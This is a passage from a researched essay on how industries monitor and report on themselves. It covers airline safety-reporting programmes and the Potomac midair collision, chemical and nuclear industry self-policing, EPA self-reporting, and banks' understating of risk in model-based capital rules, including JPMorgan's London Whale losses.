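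Pilots' ASAP programmes at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008, when they came up for renewal. The union at American accused managers of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent mistakes, NBC DFW reported. The two sides failed to agree on what American could do when it learned of an event from a source other than the pilot's report.

Wider labour disputes probably made agreement harder. American's programme ended during contract negotiations, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008), and a union may gain leverage in such talks by withdrawing from something that managers value. Relations with other staff had not broken down in the same way. In January 2009, while its pilots still had no ASAP, American opened one for more than 18,000 flight attendants.

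Delta and its pilots reached a new agreement that same month, at the FAA's urging, modelled on the programme at Northwest, with which Delta had just merged. By May US Airways had restored its programme and American was working on it. Comair's troubles spread to its mechanics, who withdrew from their own ASAP in August 2010. AINonline's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) reports that their union said it had no faith that the programme would ever be run by the rules.

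People in the industry disagreed about the two-year expiry. William Voss, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, told AeroSafety World that it made the programmes too easy to derail. American's manager of flight safety thought the problems would probably not have arisen without it, and pointed out that FOQA had no such rule. Rory Kay of the Air Line Pilots Association wanted to keep some form of renewal, because the programmes depend on trust, which people have to rebuild whenever someone new takes over. New managers accounted for most of the lapsed practices in the Mumbai mills, which suggests that Kay was right about the danger, though automatic expiry seems a drastic remedy. The FAA's 2020 guidance treats every programme as continuing and has the parties review it every two years.

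### Candour or amnesty?

Supporters of protection argue that employees would keep quiet without it. The Flight Safety Foundation and others have estimated that about 98 per cent of the information from voluntary disclosure would disappear if the people providing it faced prosecution and penalties. But the Foundation was campaigning for legal protection, and the figure is a prediction about behaviour that nobody has measured. The lapses are better evidence, because pilots at four airlines withdrew from the programmes altogether when they came to doubt the protection. The contract disputes, however, make it hard to say how much fear of punishment influenced them.

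A fatal accident in El Paso, Texas, in January 2006 illustrates the case against protecting people who report safety problems. A contract mechanic was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked for the accident to be accepted into ASAP. The committee, whose FAA member had once flown for the same airline, accepted it. The FAA proposed a $55,000 penalty against the airline, and the pilots received letters of warning. An FAA inspector, who believed the pilots had intentionally disregarded safety, complained to the Inspector General.

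The Inspector General concluded that ASAP should exclude accidents, because the program is meant to bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden and federal investigators examine accidents anyway. The FAA replied that employees might be more candid with a committee they trusted than with those investigators. The Inspector General rejected this, saying that professionals have a duty to be candid with a federal investigator. That duty does not show that employees are in fact candid, but the FAA offered no evidence for its claim.

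How much protection makes sense depends on what the airline would know without the report. If a pilot's account is the only evidence of an error, threatening punishment mostly deters the pilot from reporting it, so promising immunity sacrifices very little accountability. If radar or a colleague has already revealed the error, the airline needs the pilot's account less, and immunity can excuse conduct that the airline would otherwise have dealt with. The rules in 2009 partly followed this distinction. The FAA closed a report with no action if it was the only evidence of the error, and with a warning notice or letter of correction if there was other evidence. In 2015 the FAA dropped those administrative measures for accepted reports, and since 2018 the law has presumed that a report qualifies unless the committee finds otherwise.

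Better monitoring may strain the bargain in which an airline forgives pilots who report their own mistakes. As its recorders capture more, the airline learns something new from fewer of these reports, so it gains less by forgiving the pilots who file them. American and its pilots could not agree about events known from other sources.

The Inspector General also found signs that airlines were forgiving errors without fixing their causes. One airline received 310 ASAP reports in a quarter but listed three safety improvements. Another named missed checklist items as its most serious problem in early 2006 and still had the problem two quarters later. Repeated reports are limited evidence of inaction, since they could also mean that pilots had become more willing to admit a common mistake. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the reports with flight data or observation. When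 the Inspector General tried to check how often committees had accepted other accidents, confidentiality rules kept the auditors out of the airlines' files. Confidentiality encourages pilots to report, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether airlines act on what they learn.

### Fifteen thousand close encounters near Washington

The Inspector General wanted a national database that could reveal trends across airlines. The FAA was already building one, called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines FOQA data, ASAP reports, radar and other sources. It grew from 13 major airlines in 2009 to more than 250 participants of all kinds in 2024.

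On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, then counted the earlier warnings in the records. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives these totals for encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport:

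| Source | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| FAA radar data, analysed by ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 within 1,500 and 200 feet |
| Airlines' FOQA data | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 traffic alerts and 78 instructions to climb or descend |
| Pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
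| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |

The often-quoted figure of 15,214 thus came from radar, not from FOQA or pilots' reports. It covers 1.6 per cent of commercial flights at the airport. Many of these encounters were probably legal and uneventful, because the radar count does not exclude cases in which a helicopter pilot had the aeroplane in sight and had agreed to keep clear of it. By coincidence, 85 is both the number of closest radar encounters and the number of pilots' reports.

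FOQA missed the most dangerous encounters because its figures come from the collision-warning system on airliners. Below 900 feet, where the helicopter route ran, that system does not issue instructions to climb or descend, because it would give too many false alarms. It still gives simpler traffic alerts there, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record them for FOQA. An analyst using the standard measure would even have been somewhat reassured, because flights near the airport received 13.9 climb or descend instructions per 10,000, compared with 21.7 nationally.

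The radar data had no such blind spot, but nobody used them to track how often aircraft came too close. An automated FAA system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They classed none of the 874 as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. This gap between alert and response, which also appears in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, had other causes here too.

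PSA reviewed its pilots' reports and flight data, and checked ASIAS data every month. But it had no access to the radar measurements of how close aircraft came to each other, and it identified no heightened risk of a collision with a helicopter. The Army did not take part in ASIAS. Defence Department policy required a FOQA programme for military aircraft, but the Army's helicopters had none because the requirement came without funding. Over 13 months, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of route where the collision happened rose above the permitted altitude at least once. The Army did not know this because it did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, according to Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation of the NTSB's findings.

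Controllers at the airport's tower had seen the danger without any of these systems. After a near miss in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or closing the part of the route beside the airport. The FAA didn't act, and members recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on pilots' charts at the riskiest places, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused, saying the term applied to movements on the ground. The NTSB's finding of probable cause, quoted by AVweb, includes the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data.

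More candour would have helped only a little, because the controllers who knew most about the route had already raised the problem with their superiors, and the FAA did not move the route. Controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable filing voluntary reports, which the FAA could not use to discipline them. Elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organisation, some staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final.

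The records also did not reach some people who could have used them. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners, because the FAA had no routine way to tell them. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

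## Chemical makers and nuclear operators: two industries that policed themselves

Airlines monitor themselves under a bargain with their regulator. American chemical makers and nuclear power companies went further and set up their own programmes to hold each other to safety standards. Each industry did this after a disaster at one company's plant damaged the reputation of all the other companies.

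### Why rivals pay for an accident

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

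Investors made a similar judgement. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) tracked other companies' share prices for five days after each of 92 accidents in the industry that killed or injured someone between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. In the five years after Bhopal, the drop was about 1.1 per cent. Over the whole period, the company that had the accident lost an average of about 1.4 per cent.

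Suppose an industry consists of ten companies of equal value. On these figures, an accident in the late 1980s would have cost the company responsible 1.4 per cent of its value, and the other nine a combined 9.9 per cent of one company's value. A company deciding what to spend on preventing accidents would therefore count only about an eighth of what shareholders across the industry stood to lose, though this estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods. Since each company loses money when another has an accident, all ten could gain from a common standard that everyone kept, but each might gain even more by ignoring it while the others kept it.

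In the private-benefit model, a rival's loss is part of *H*, the harm to outsiders. An industry code is meant to make each company take that loss into account. It does less for people living near the plants, because their injuries matter to the other companies only if the public hears of them and blames the industry.

Codes also attract companies with poor records, which have the most to gain because membership makes them look like everyone else. Once they join, they can skip the work the code requires. Voluntary AI accords share this risk. American antitrust law often limits how far a trade association can punish its members. King and Lenox expected some companies to take part anyway. A company as large as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it may gain from improving it even if others contribute nothing.

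### A code without an iron fist

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes listed more than 100 management practices for areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

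The codes specified what companies had to do but let them choose what results to aim for. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox wrote their paper.

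Members were supposed to be open about their policies. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, phoned 192 plants in the programme and asked nine questions about those policies. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). In 1996 the association began to have other companies review each member's procedures. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

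King and Lenox tested whether membership reduced pollution. They used the federal register of toxic releases, which Porter and van der Linde had praised for alerting managers to waste. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business.

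Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members, although the difference was not statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed it. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could cite real progress that owed little to its membership.

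Responsible Care did more for share prices. Barnett and King found that after 1989 an average accident had a negligible effect on other companies' value, because accidents at member companies did less damage to it than before. They think the most likely reason is better communication, since members gave thousands of plant tours and the association helped coordinate the response to accidents. They also tested whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the change and found no sign of it.

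Fishermen who share a depleted fishery have to catch fewer fish, but as King and Lenox point out, chemical companies that share a bad reputation can try to change public opinion instead of their own practices. The companies seem to have done roughly that.

### Fewer accidents, more pollution

Two later studies by the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran reached opposite conclusions about two of the programme's aims. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

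In the raw figures, members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 for non-members. But companies with dangerous plants may have been more likely to join. To correct for this, the economists needed something that encouraged a company to join without affecting its accidents. They chose the share of its toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal rules would force it to cut anyway. The programme's pollution code added little to the costs of a company with a high share, so it could gain good publicity by joining at little extra expense. By this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

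The larger estimate is shaky. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the same research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants without the programme. Their estimate for accidents that involved process failures or breaches of safety rules related to the codes is 6.70. This narrower category can't contain more accidents than the total, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Both effects are significant only at the 10 per cent level, the loosest conventional one, and the effect on fatal accidents isn't significant even at that level. The matching estimate doesn't have the same inconsistency, but it can't correct for dangers that the data don't record.

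*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied pollution at 3,278 plants over the same years. Members' plants released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year. The size of this gap is uncertain too. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution per employee at somewhat fewer plants. It found no reduction on average, and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in only some versions of the analysis. King and Lenox did not find that membership reduced pollution either.

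We would expect this pattern from self-interested companies. An explosion wrecks a company's equipment, halts production and raises its insurance premiums, so preventing it adds to *B*, the company's own gain from monitoring. But most of the damage from routine emissions falls on other people.

However, accidents and emissions also differ in cost and regulation, and either difference could produce the same result. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that safety depends heavily on senior managers' attention, which the programme could provide cheaply. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and those from leading firms put pressure on laggards at quarterly regional meetings. Cutting emissions, by contrast, required new equipment. Workplace inspectors could also fine a company for breaching safety rules, while several of the pollutants on the register were unregulated.

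### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the association approved the independent audits that critics had asked for. From 2005 every member had to have an independent auditor certify its management system and renew the certificate every three years.

The auditors seem to have made little difference. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other companies at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

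In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggest that certification could not reduce accidents further because companies already had their own reasons to prevent them. They also found no significant difference between members' and non-members' accidents from 1995 to 2010. Any benefit of membership may therefore have been limited to the early years, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

That explanation does not work for emissions, which companies had much less reason of their own to cut. A likelier problem is that the auditors certified management practices, and a plant can follow a proper procedure for setting targets while setting ones that are easy to meet. Certification also does not by itself punish anyone. The nuclear industry had both of the things that Andrew King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, argues effective programmes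 need: impartial evaluation and some means of disciplining members, such as campaigners' pressure or the threat of regulation.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Share prices fell across the electricity industry, and later that year companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees adapted that phrase for the title of the standard account of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

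INPO sends teams to inspect each plant against standards stricter than the regulator's. The inspectors include staff on loan from other operators, so they know where a plant is likely to cut corners. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, credits its success partly to blunt language, numerical grades and follow-up on what the inspectors find. The grades are confidential, so an operator can be frank with the inspectors without giving material to journalists or lawyers, much as American pilots can be with their airlines' reporting committees.

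The inspectors brief the plant's chief executive directly, and chief executives discuss performance at the institute's conferences. An executive at the power company NRG Energy said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that their peers challenge them over what they have done and how they plan to improve. Another industry official said that when the institute's head calls, "you call him back immediately". The chemical industry's chief executives also met and pressed each other, but they relied on each company's assessments of itself.

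A poor performer in the nuclear industry can also lose money. Ellis lists insurance rates among the ways the institute holds companies to account. The blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the nuclear regulator, writes that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner in the country must help pay if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Reactor owners would therefore pay directly for a rival's accident, whereas rivals in the ten-company example suffered only through their share prices. The insurance rates make a careless operator bear some of the risk it creates for the other owners.

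The institute can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a reactor. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Because the institute went to the NRC so rarely, it could keep operators' confidence, but they still knew it could report them.

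The agency relied on the institute in turn. After Three Mile Island, the agency considered assessing how well companies managed their plants, but the industry resisted inspections it thought intrusive. According to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the agency left the matter to the institute in the mid-1980s.

Rees judged the institute highly successful. This is hard to confirm with statistics because nearly every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no nonmembers to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, so better safety could have come from the institute or from the stricter rules. King and Lenox add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, both of which make it easier to hold members to an agreement.

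### Does the profit motive make reactors safer?

Around 2000, changes in electricity markets created something closer to an experiment. About half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. Safety got no worse at the sold reactors and may have improved. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also generated more electricity.

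A nuclear plant is expensive to build but comparatively cheap to run, so an owner selling at market prices loses a large profit each day the reactor is idle. Regulated utilities lost less from an outage because they could often recover their costs through the prices they charged. The Mumbai mills likewise kept up their reviews of stopped looms more reliably than their reviews of flawed cloth.

Researchers dispute whether the sales improved safety. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in data and method and re-examined emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures of reactor safety. They found a much smaller effect than the original work had, and it was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) defended the original work in *Comment*. Neither side reports that the profit motive made safety worse.

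Hausman (2014) describes limits to the argument in a summary for a London School of Economics blog. The figures count small failures and cannot directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. The law also limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophe, so the owner's self-interest in preventing one is too weak. The argument also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because a long shutdown is much of what the owner fears. An owner that expects to close a reactor soon has less future profit to protect and may skip repairs.

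### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the reactor vessel's lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel and left only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer then at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that if the lining had burst, the loss of water could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island.

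Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor quickly. The reactor then stood idle for more than a year, so the delays were a bad decision even for the plant's owner, FirstEnergy. The company had a strong interest in finding the corrosion, but every inspection was sure to cost money, and for years skipping them had no visible consequences. The profit motive gave operators a reason to prevent outages, but it also gave these managers a reason to rush the checks that would have prevented this one.

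The outside checks also failed. Lochbaum (2008) points out that a declining plant falls below the institute's standards before it falls below the regulator's, which are lower. If the institute's enforcement had worked, it would have corrected the problems at Davis-Besse before the plant broke federal rules. Lochbaum also cites long-running problems at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona and the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan.

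This argument counts only the institute's failures. The institute may have corrected problems at many other plants in time. Because it keeps its grades confidential, outsiders cannot work out how often it succeeds and have to rely on what the industry tells them or on evidence from later accidents.

### Does self-policing need an inspector?

The nuclear and chemical industries differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the regulator's effect. American environmental law offers a more direct test. Under its Audit Policy, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations and report them. American airlines offer their pilots a similar arrangement, except that the pilots report as individuals.

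In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Companies may have feared that inspectors would find the violations anyway. Self-reporting therefore depended partly on inspections, even though it was supposed to reduce the need for them.

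Companies that report their own violations don't always behave better afterwards. A second study by the same two researchers, summarised in strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, found that the policy worked for companies with good records, which earned fewer inspections. Companies with a history of violations showed no significant improvement and needed as much scrutiny as before. Similarly, the hospitals' hand-washing badges helped most on wards that already had good habits.

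A 2010 article by Short and Toffel examined when plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, but less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of penalties. A company that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away, whereas one that volunteers may already have managers who intend to do the work. Those managers can then point to regular inspections when colleagues would rather save the money.

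None of these studies assigned inspections at random. Regulators often inspect plants because they suspect trouble, and plants in trouble also have more violations to report. Even so, the results point to a problem with the EPA's bargain. The agency rewards companies for policing themselves by inspecting them less often, and if it rewards too many, it removes some of the inspections that helped make their promises reliable.

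## Banks: when a firm's own risk measurements set its regulatory burden

Bank regulators let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and trades, and require more capital from a bank when its estimate is high. This gives banks an incentive to report low risk, whereas the EPA encourages companies to report their own violations by treating those that do more leniently.

Capital is money from a bank's shareholders rather than from deposits or other borrowing. Shareholders bear losses first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before depositors or taxpayers have to pay. Without regulation, banks tend to fund themselves with less capital than would be best for everyone else, because deposit insurance and the hope of a bailout let them borrow cheaply even when they take large risks.

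### From fixed weights to the bank's own estimates

The rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors whose agreements each country writes into its own law. Its first agreement, in 1988, gave every asset one of a few fixed weights between 0 and 100 per cent. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight and added up the results to get its "risk-weighted assets", and its capital had to be at least 8 per cent of that total. A loan to a company generally counted in full, whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the main complaint, which was that banks could earn more interest by choosing the riskier borrowers among those with the same weight, without needing extra capital.

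Large banks had meanwhile built statistical models to manage their own risks. For trading, the usual measure was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. A bank with a one-day VaR of $50 million at the 99 per cent level expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, but the figure does not show how much more.

In 1996 the Basel Committee agreed to let banks use these models to set the capital they held against trading risk. The second Basel agreement, which took effect in 2007, extended the idea to loans. A bank could estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement.

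German supervisors approved a loan model only if the bank had already used it internally for at least three years and could show it was suitable for managing risk. Regulators call such a condition a "use test". A bank that bases its lending on inaccurate risk estimates will lose money, so the test was meant to let regulators rely on estimates that banks already had a reason to keep accurate.

### How a lower estimate frees capital

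For trading, the capital rule that Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, describe comes down to roughly this:

*capital = k × √10 × one-day VaR*

The √10 turns a one-day loss into a ten-day loss, and *k* is a safety multiplier that starts at 3. Regulators back-test the model by counting "exceptions", the days when the bank lost more than its VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three in a year of 250 trading days. *k* stays at 3 for up to four exceptions, then rises with further exceptions to 4 at ten or more.

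Suppose a bank's true VaR is $50 million but it reports $40 million, which is 20 per cent too low. If its daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, it should have about eight exceptions a year.

| Invented case | Reported VaR | *k* | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | $50 million | 3.00 | $474 million |
| 20% too low, not yet detected | $40 million | 3.00 | $379 million |
| 20% too low, eight exceptions | $40 million | 3.75 | $474 million |
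| 20% too low, ten or more exceptions | $40 million | 4.00 | $506 million |

The low estimate reduces the bank's capital requirement by $95 million until enough exceptions occur to raise the multiplier, which may never happen in a calm market. With eight exceptions, the higher multiplier raises the requirement to what it would have been with an accurate report. The Basel Committee chose the multipliers to do roughly that, so they correct the shortfall from then on but do not penalize the bank for the months when it had too little capital.

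After detection, the bank must also prove to its supervisor that the model is sound, and in extreme cases the supervisor can stop the bank from using it. A healthy bank will probably think the saving is not worth the trouble. But a few months' delay can be very valuable to a bank that would otherwise have to sell new shares in a bad market.

### Sixteen banks and their bad days

Begley and colleagues tested whether banks understate their risk, using the value-at-risk (VaR) figures and exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR) that 16 large American, Canadian and European banks published between 2002 and 2013. Accurate models would have produced 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks' average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54, but their quarterly rate rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006, when they seem to have overstated their risk, to 1.52 in 2007–2009.

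The financial crisis might explain that jump by itself, because prices moved far more than past data suggested they would. The economists therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. With some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that this corresponds to reporting VaR about 20 per cent too low. Extra risk-taking can't easily explain the result, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher VaR, so its losses shouldn't exceed VaR more often.

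Bad modelling is harder to rule out, because a bank that misjudged the crisis could have lost capital and had unexpected trading losses in the same months. To separate the two explanations, the economists compared banks on either side of the point at which penalties begin, since a bank already heading for extra scrutiny has less to lose by under-reporting. Banks just past that point had 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks below it. However, the first group contains only 24 observations, and a bank with a poor model would also keep having exceptions. Better evidence is that the link between low equity and exceptions was stronger where under-reporting would have saved more, at banks with large trading businesses and after a fall in the bank's share price. The link was also much stronger in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators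 badly needed reliable figures.

A bank can report a low value at risk (VaR) without falsifying any data. It has to choose a simulation method, a holding period and how many years of past prices to use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that these choices systematically affect reported risk, and that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods.

### One borrower, two German banks

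Loans allow a closer comparison because two banks often lend to the same company. Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 had chosen the model-based approach, and supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements were still set by fixed weights. It reported default estimates for both groups.

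When a company borrowed from two of these banks and only one had moved its loan to the model-based approach, both still estimated the chance that the company would default in the next year. The estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they determined the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, this reduced the requirement on an unsecured loan from about 5.9 or 6.1 per cent of the loan to 5.2 per cent.

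The lower estimates were also wrong. In every year of the study, more of the model-based loans defaulted than the banks had predicted, while predictions for the waiting loans were about right or slightly too high. The error was largest among the borrowers rated safest, where the formula gives the biggest capital saving for a small cut in the estimate. In the quarter of model-based loans rated safest, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

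The banks seem to have known that the model-based loans were riskier than their estimates implied, since they charged higher interest on these loans, even when lending to the same company in the same year. The economists could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample, and a bank may charge more for reasons other than risk. Still, higher rates would be odd if the loans were as safe as estimated.

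Behn and colleagues found that estimates for existing loans did not drop when a portfolio moved to the new approach, and that the problem was worst in loans granted after the reform. This suggests that banks gave less weight to unfavourable information that is hard to put into numbers, such as doubts about a company's managers. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and an outsider could hardly prove that a loan officer had ignored such a doubt.

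### JPMorgan halves its measured risk

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies can repay their debts. The trades were so large that the market called the London trader behind them the "London Whale". The chairman of the Senate subcommittee that investigated the trades summarised its findings in a letter to bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

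The losses arose in the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. In late 2011 the bank's leaders told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost $400 million or more. One of their managers instead proposed a reduction of about $7 billion from changing the models and only $2 billion from changing the positions.

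The division already had an analyst working on a new VaR model. In January 2012 the division's VaR exceeded both its own limit and the limit for the whole bank on four consecutive days. Staff hurried the new model through the bank's internal review, which approved it with questions still open. The new model halved measured VaR on its first day, which ended the breach. The traders then bought billions of dollars' worth of additional contracts. Over three months the face value of the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

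The new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff typed trading data by hand, and mistakes in the formulas understated the risk. According to an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion on 10 May and stated in its quarterly report that its disclosure controls were effective. That month it went back to the old model, and the division's VaR nearly doubled.

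The traders' complaint about the old model had some basis. The analyst told the subcommittee that losses should have exceeded the model's VaR on at least five days in 100, but had not done so once in the previous year, when an accurate model would have produced about a dozen such days. But when the subcommittee compared the two models, it found the old one much more accurate about the whale trades, and people who wanted a lower figure were poorly placed to judge how much lower it should be.

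Better VaR figures might not have stopped the trading. At the end of February, JPMorgan estimated the division's worst-case loss over a year at $6.3 billion, using another model that it ran for its capital requirement but did not use day to day. A senior risk manager called the result "garbage". The estimate came close to the final loss partly by luck, because the traders enlarged the portfolio in March, but it was early enough to prevent those purchases.

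In March the same analyst emailed colleagues a plan to divide the derivatives between two capital models in whatever way gave the lowest requirement. Several rebuked him for writing it down. The bank then adopted a version of the plan.

### What a price does to a measurement

A bank needs accurate risk estimates for its own purposes, just as a weaving mill needs to know why its looms stop. In the private-benefit model, exposure leads a firm to monitor less. Banks can't measure less when regulators require the measurement, so their estimates become distorted instead. Once a high figure costs money, staff look harder for reasons it might be too high than for reasons it might be too low, and they can arrive at a conveniently low number without lying. Internal limits can create the same pressure as regulation, since JPMorgan's traders were also trying to escape the bank's own limits. The use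 test doesn't prevent the problem either. The German banks apparently set interest rates using information that their reported estimates left out, while JPMorgan relied on its reduced VaR figure and misled itself.

### What regulators kept and what they limited

American aviation regulators agreed not to use airlines' flight data to punish them. Bank regulators cannot make the same promise about banks' risk measurements without giving up the purpose of those measurements, which is to decide how much capital a bank needs. They could return to fixed risk weights. Behn and colleagues cite the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, who argue that a crude rule can work better than a refined one that regulators cannot enforce.

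But fixed weights would bring back the incentive to pick risky borrowers, and the German models contained useful information. They were better than the models still awaiting approval at identifying which borrowers would later default, even though they underestimated the group's overall risk. To win approval, banks also had to gather records of past loans and build costly systems for managing risk. Banks that adopted the models benefited, increasing their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the mostly smaller banks that did not.

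Regulators have mostly kept the models and tried to limit the damage. Back-testing remains part of the Basel rules for trading, but its results depend on what a bank counts as a loss. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees, commissions and income from trading within the day. That income, which VaR does not cover, can offset a trading loss and hide an exception, so a poor model may pass. Loan models are even harder to test. Among 1,000 of the safest German loans, the banks' estimates implied about one default every two years, and a supervisor would need to see several defaults before concluding that the model was wrong.

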